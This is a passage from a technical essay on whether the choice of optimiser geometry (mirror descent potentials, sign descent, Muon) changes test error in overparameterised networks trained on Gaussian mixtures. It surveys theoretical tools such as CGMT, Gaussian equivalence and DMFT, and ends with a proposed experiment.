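Even a network with two ReLU units and fixed output weights breaks these conditions. Let its output be max(0, w₁·x) − max(0, w₂·x). The inputs are now inside the ReLU, so the random matrix no longer enters through a simple product. Treating s₁ = w₁·x and s₂ = w₂·x as extra variables for each training example restores the products, but this gives two products with the same matrix, and the theorem allows only one. The fitting condition for an example with target 1 also becomes max(0, s₁) − max(0, s₂) = 1, which is not convex. The pairs (1, −1)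 and (2, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (1.5, 0) gives 1.5.

An analysis could also treat the hidden units' outputs as the data, since the score is linear in the output weights. But these outputs aren't Gaussian, because a ReLU unit without a threshold returns exactly zero for half of all inputs from a Gaussian centred at zero. If training also changes w₁ and w₂, the hidden outputs depend on the training labels, so the matrix of outputs is no longer independent of the rest of the problem.

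Solving the minimisation problem might still not identify the network that training finds. For example, gradient flow on a model with output ab, target 1 and starting weights (2, 0) keeps a² − b² at 4, so it ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The interpolating solution closest to the start is (2.11, 0.47), and the one with the smallest norm is (1, 1). Gradient flow misses the closest solution only slightly here, but in the earlier two-neuron example, training ended at a KKT point with about half the largest possible margin.

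*A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers* (2020) explains that without convexity, only Gordon's lower bound on the original problem's value still holds. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (2026) gives a version of this bound in which w can be a function of other parameters, such as the product of the layers in a linear network. The upper bound requires that function to be affine (linear plus a constant), which a product of layers is not.

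The lower bound could still be useful. Suppose it shows that every interpolating solution that aligns poorly with the class difference has a potential of at least 5. If training finds an interpolating solution with a potential of 4, that solution must align better. This argument would bound the test error without identifying the exact solution, but only if training gets close enough to the minimum potential.

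### Freezing the hidden layer

The nearest extension of the linear model keeps the hidden layer at its random starting weights and trains only the output weights. This random-feature model is linear in its trained weights. Bosch, Panahi and colleagues calculated its test error for the ℓ1 norm and many other penalties in *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022).

Their proof uses Gaussian equivalence, which means that Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance lead to the same training and test errors in the high-dimensional limit. If W is the random hidden layer and σ an odd activation function such as tanh, the replacement is

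σ(Wx/√d) → ρ₁Wx/√d + ρ₂g,

where g is independent Gaussian noise. For tanh, ρ₁ is about 0.61 and ρ₂ about 0.17, so the linear part supplies about 93% of each feature's variance.

The new features are correlated, which causes more trouble for other ℓp norms than for ℓ2. Rotating the weight vector can remove the correlations and leaves the ℓ2 norm unchanged, but it changes the other ℓp norms. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its ℓ1 norm from 1 to 1.41. Because the norm changes, the minimisation no longer splits into one problem per weight. Bosch and colleagues handled this by applying the CGMT several times, which left only four scalars to find.

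The earlier analysis assumed a single Gaussian cloud of inputs and an explicit penalty. A version for interpolating classifiers would need two classes and a penalty that shrinks to zero. The hidden features of two classes generally have different covariances, which the newer min-max theorem of Akhtiamov and colleagues allows. The proof would also have to establish Gaussian equivalence for the mixture. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies cases where such equivalence fails.

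Such a theorem could prove the first claim, that potentials differ in test error, and supply the formula for the third. It could not reproduce the reversal between sparse and dense class differences. If W has independent Gaussian entries, rotating the inputs doesn't change the distribution of the features. With isotropic noise and class means at μ and −μ, a difference in one coordinate and one of the same length spread over all coordinates therefore give the same average test error, whatever the potential on the output weights. The match between potential and input coordinates can matter only if the first layer is trained.

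### One gradient step on a Gaussian mixture

In *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, Demir and Doğan (2025) took only one gradient step on the first layer, then fitted the output weights to new data with an ℓ2 penalty. The inputs came from a Gaussian mixture.

The gradient of the first layer is approximately a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where v measures how each input coordinate varies with the label. The gradient step therefore makes the hidden units more sensitive to one direction, v. Demir and Doğan could again replace the hidden features with Gaussian ones after fixing the class and the input's positions along v and a few other special directions.

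They also proved that replacing the activation function with a polynomial plus noise doesn't change the limiting errors. The polynomial is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs. Its degree depends on how fast the product of the learning rate and the largest variance of the data grows with the input dimension d. If the product grows like d^0.4, degree 1 is enough, so the network does no better than a noisy linear model. If it grows like d^0.7, the degree is 3.

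In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 training examples, the network and its polynomial equivalent had nearly the same test error for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units. The two also agreed on artificial Fashion-MNIST images, for example when classifying T-shirts against trousers. These images came from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, and Demir and Doğan removed each class's mean, rescaled the images and added noise to make them fit the theory.

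The main gap between this work and the linear result is that the theorem assumes every class has mean zero, whereas Akhtiamov and Hassibi's classes differ only in their means. Demir and Doğan discuss how to relax the zero-mean assumption. They also needed new data for the second layer, because the updated first layer already depends on the old data.

The analysis covers only an ordinary gradient step, but the rank-one form suggests how other optimisers would differ. If the gradient were exactly uvᵀ, a sign step would move each hidden unit's weights along sign(v) instead of v, much as Adam replaces a class mean with its signs in linear classification. A spectral step would keep v. But the real gradient also has a small remainder, which could flip the signs of many entries in a sign step, and an exact spectral step would raise all the remainder's singular values to the size of the main one.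 A theorem would have to control both effects, and could then establish the first two claims for a network at the very start of feature learning.

### Diagonal and deep linear networks

Diagonal linear networks may be the easiest two-layer networks to analyse, because the existing theorem almost covers them. Each effective weight is w = u² − v², with u and v starting at the same positive value. Suppose mirror flow trains u and v with a potential that is a sum of φ over the individual weights. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to w, and let s be minus the integral of g over time. Then

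du/ds = 2u/φ″(u) and dv/ds = −2v/φ″(v).

Both u and v depend on the training history only through s, and w increases with s as long as u and v stay positive. So w follows mirror flow, with a convex potential whose derivative maps w back to s. One could put that potential into the 2023 theorem of Akhtiamov and Hassibi and calculate the test error on both of their Gaussian mixtures. This would test all three claims for a network whose output is nonlinear in its trained weights. However, the network would still compute a linear function of its input, and no two of its effective weights would share a parameter.

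Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculated the test error of these networks throughout training by gradient flow, for regression on isotropic Gaussian inputs. When the true weights are sparse, smaller starting values lead to a lower final test error but slower convergence. On the two Gaussian mixtures, training from large starting values should behave like SGD and training from small ones like ℓ1-SMD, so the better starting scale should differ between the two mixtures.

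Fully connected linear networks are harder to analyse because their effective weights share parameters. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) solves the training dynamics of idealised Muon on two-layer and deeper linear networks, with and without gradient noise. The solution assumes whitened data, meaning the input dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An overparameterised problem with fewer training examples than input dimensions can't meet this condition, because the examples don't vary at all in some directions.

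### Following training step by step

The CGMT describes only the end point of training, and only if that point is a minimiser. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method from statistical physics, follows the whole training process, so it doesn't need convexity. In high dimensions, each weight interacts with all the others through the data. DMFT replaces this interaction with random noise and a memory term that depends on the weight's own past values. The statistics of both depend on averages over all the weights, and solving for these averages gives the training and test error at each step.

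*Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (2020) applied the method to Gaussian mixtures. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues, 2022) proved the equations for SGD and momentum on Gaussian data. The proof covers two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden units, which can still be overparameterised because q hidden units and d inputs give at least qd weights.

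Mirror descent fits the same framework if its potential is a sum of one term per weight, as Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020) noted in *The estimation error of general first order methods*. Each step multiplies by the data matrix or its transpose and applies a fixed function to every coordinate. Their theorems require these functions to have bounded slope. For the ℓ3 potential, the function that recovers the weights is a signed square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. Adding λw²/2 to the potential limits the slope to 1/λ, so smoothed ℓp potentials qualify. Sign descent doesn't qualify, because the sign function jumps at zero, but *Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling* (2025) doesn't require differentiability. *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method* (Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2026) gives a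 new proof of the DMFT equations for this class of algorithms.

Training time is a harder obstacle. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) notes that the exact descriptions hold essentially over a constant time horizon as the dimensions go to infinity. For the most general algorithms, *State evolution beyond first-order methods I* (2025) shows that they can be accurate only if the number of steps grows more slowly than log n. For n = 50,000, log n is about 11, while training to interpolation usually takes thousands of steps. The descriptions can remain accurate for much longer for particular algorithms, but each algorithm needs its own proof.

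Exact results for non-Euclidean optimisers so far cover linear models. *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (Xiao, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) derived equations for the test error of sign descent and conjectured an extension to Adam. *Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compared sign descent with Muon on data whose variances fall off as a power law with exponent α. Muon reaches a given loss sooner when α is above 2 and the target is complex enough, while sign descent is faster when α is below 1. For α between 1 and 2, which method is faster can depend on how low the loss must go. The ranking depends on the data, as stated in the second claim, but because every step uses new examples, it concerns training speed rather than which interpolating solution training finds.

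Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, isolated the effect of speed by studying SGD with steps of fixed length in a random-feature model and in linearised ResNets. With very small steps, this method follows the same path as gradient flow but at a different speed, so a loss that falls like t^(−0.5) under gradient flow falls like t^(−2) instead.

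Bordelon and Pehlevan derived dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) equations for deep networks in 2022. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), these equations have closed-form solutions for deep linear networks but need numerical approximation for nonlinear ones. The equations matched the training of wide convolutional networks on two classes of CIFAR images. In *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, Huffman and Cohen (2026) proved that an idealised Adam on infinitely many neurons converges to equilibria, and checked the main assumptions for a regularised two-layer network. Their theorem does not cover test error.

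The most direct test of the third claim would be a DMFT calculation for smoothed ℓp mirror descent on a two-layer ReLU network with a few hidden units, trained on the two Gaussian mixtures. Even a numerical solution would predict the test error from the potential and the data distribution.

### A proposed experiment

An experiment could test the first two claims without such a theorem. The design proposed below is based on the linear results.

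The data would have 1,000 input dimensions, 100 training examples and isotropic noise of strength 1, with class means at μ and −μ. In the sparse condition, μ is (2, 0, …, 0). In the dense condition, μ has the same length but a random direction. The best possible error is 0.023 in both. Each condition would also have a version with the same random rotation applied to all training and test inputs, as in the test by Kim and colleagues. Rotated sparse data have the same distribution as dense data, so any systematic difference between those two conditions would mean the code has a mistake.

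Linear models trained with the same code would serve as a control. The formula derived earlier gives an error of about 0.155 for gradient descent in all four conditions. ℓ1-SMD should have an error of about 0.06 on the original sparse data and a higher error than gradient descent in the other conditions.

The main runs would train fully connected ReLU networks of several depths and widths, using gradient descent, hypentropy and smoothed ℓp potentials with p = 1.1, 3 and 10. For each network, runs with different potentials would start from the same random weights. These comparisons would be repeated with the weights at several scales, because the scale changes how a potential acts. One set of runs would use each potential in every layer, and another would use it only in the first layer, where a weight still corresponds to an input coordinate.

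Since one direction separates these classes, a network could succeed by learning a linear function. A harder version would put class +1 at μ₁ and −μ₁ and class −1 at μ₂ and −μ₂, with μ₁ and μ₂ perpendicular. Every linear classifier without a threshold then has an error of exactly 1/2. This version would need more training examples.

### Keeping other explanations out

The experiment could first use squared loss, which would match the linear theorem and avoid the slow drift towards a maximum margin, and then logistic loss. With either loss, the comparison should be made at several fixed values of the training loss, because perfect training accuracy is not a precise enough stopping point.

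In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) studied linear classification of matrices with some wrong training labels. Each matrix contained a class signal and its own noise pattern, which the classifier could use to memorise the label. When all the noise patterns shared a direction, spectral descent generalised almost perfectly and gradient descent was close to chance. When the patterns pointed in many directions, gradient descent did better. But a single step of spectral descent could fit all the training labels and generalise well, and further training made it substantially worse. Which method generalises better can therefore depend on when training stops, even among solutions that fit every label.

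Each potential should have its own learning-rate search with the same number of trials, using validation data to choose the rate and separate test data to report the error. A second comparison should use very small steps. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) analyses a diagonal linear network with one training example and finds that the solution with the smallest norm generally differs from the one with the lowest sharpness, and that neither property is enough for the best generalisation. If a different potential generalises best when the steps shrink, the potential alone doesn't explain the original ranking.

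The experiment should measure each network's margin in every norm and its Bregman distance from its starting point under every potential, since an optimiser's name doesn't guarantee its geometry, as Wu and colleagues showed for Muon. It should also measure how strongly the output responds to changes along μ compared with other directions, which corresponds to the angle θ in the linear theory. With 100,000 test examples, the sampling error in a test error of 0.15 is about 0.1 percentage points. Test error will vary more than this between training sets, so the networks for each potential should be trained on the same 20 or more datasets.

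### What each view predicts

The table gives the predictions for the plain networks and two variations. One is a very wide network in the lazy regime, trained with smooth potentials centred at the starting weights. The other adds a trainable scale factor to each input, which biases ordinary gradient descent towards sparse solutions.

| Condition | The linear result carries over | The training regime decides | Architecture and data dominate |
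|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, original axes | ℓ1-like potentials win | ℓ1-like potentials win if hidden units learn features | Small gaps |
| Sparse, rotated | Gradient descent wins | Gradient descent wins if hidden units learn features | Small gaps |
| Dense, either version | Gradient descent wins | Gradient descent wins if hidden units learn features | Small gaps |
| Very wide and lazy | Gaps remain | Gaps vanish | Small gaps |
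| Input scale factors added | Potentials still differ | Potentials still differ if hidden units learn features | The added factors change the error more than the potential does |

The first view would be weakened if one potential generalised best on both the original and the rotated sparse data, or if the gaps in generalisation disappeared once the training losses matched. For two-layer networks, the theorem of Liang and Montúfar already contradicts this view's prediction in the lazy row, so that row can test the view only in deeper networks.

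The second view would lose support if the gap stayed the same however wide the network was and however little its weights moved, or if a network learned features but showed no gap.

Testing the third view requires deciding in advance what counts as a small gap in error. A reasonable standard is the change in error from adding the input scale factors or altering the depth. If switching the potential changed the error by as much, and the potential that did better on sparse data did worse on rotated data, the optimiser would have more than a minor influence on these tasks.

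### Which claim each outcome would support

A repeatable difference in test error between runs with the same starting weights and training loss would support the first claim, even if it appeared on only one dataset. The best evidence for the second claim would be an ℓ1-like potential that beat gradient descent on the sparse data but lost to it after a rotation that left the problem equally hard. If gradient descent instead won on the sparse data and lost after the rotation, the better method would still depend on the data, but the linear theory's predictions would be wrong in both cases.

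Positive results on Gaussian data would not show that the effect holds for photographs, so an intermediate step would be to train on generated images like those of Demir and Doğan, which provide unlimited test data. Fully connected networks would suit the rotation test better than convolutional ones, because rotating the pixel values destroys the local patterns that convolutions use.

The experiment can show how complicated a formula would have to be, though it can't prove the third claim. In the linear model with isotropic noise, three numbers determine the test error, whatever the potential. If networks trained with different potentials had the same measured response to μ, a similarly short formula might exist if their test errors also matched, but the formula would have to include more information about the network if their errors differed.
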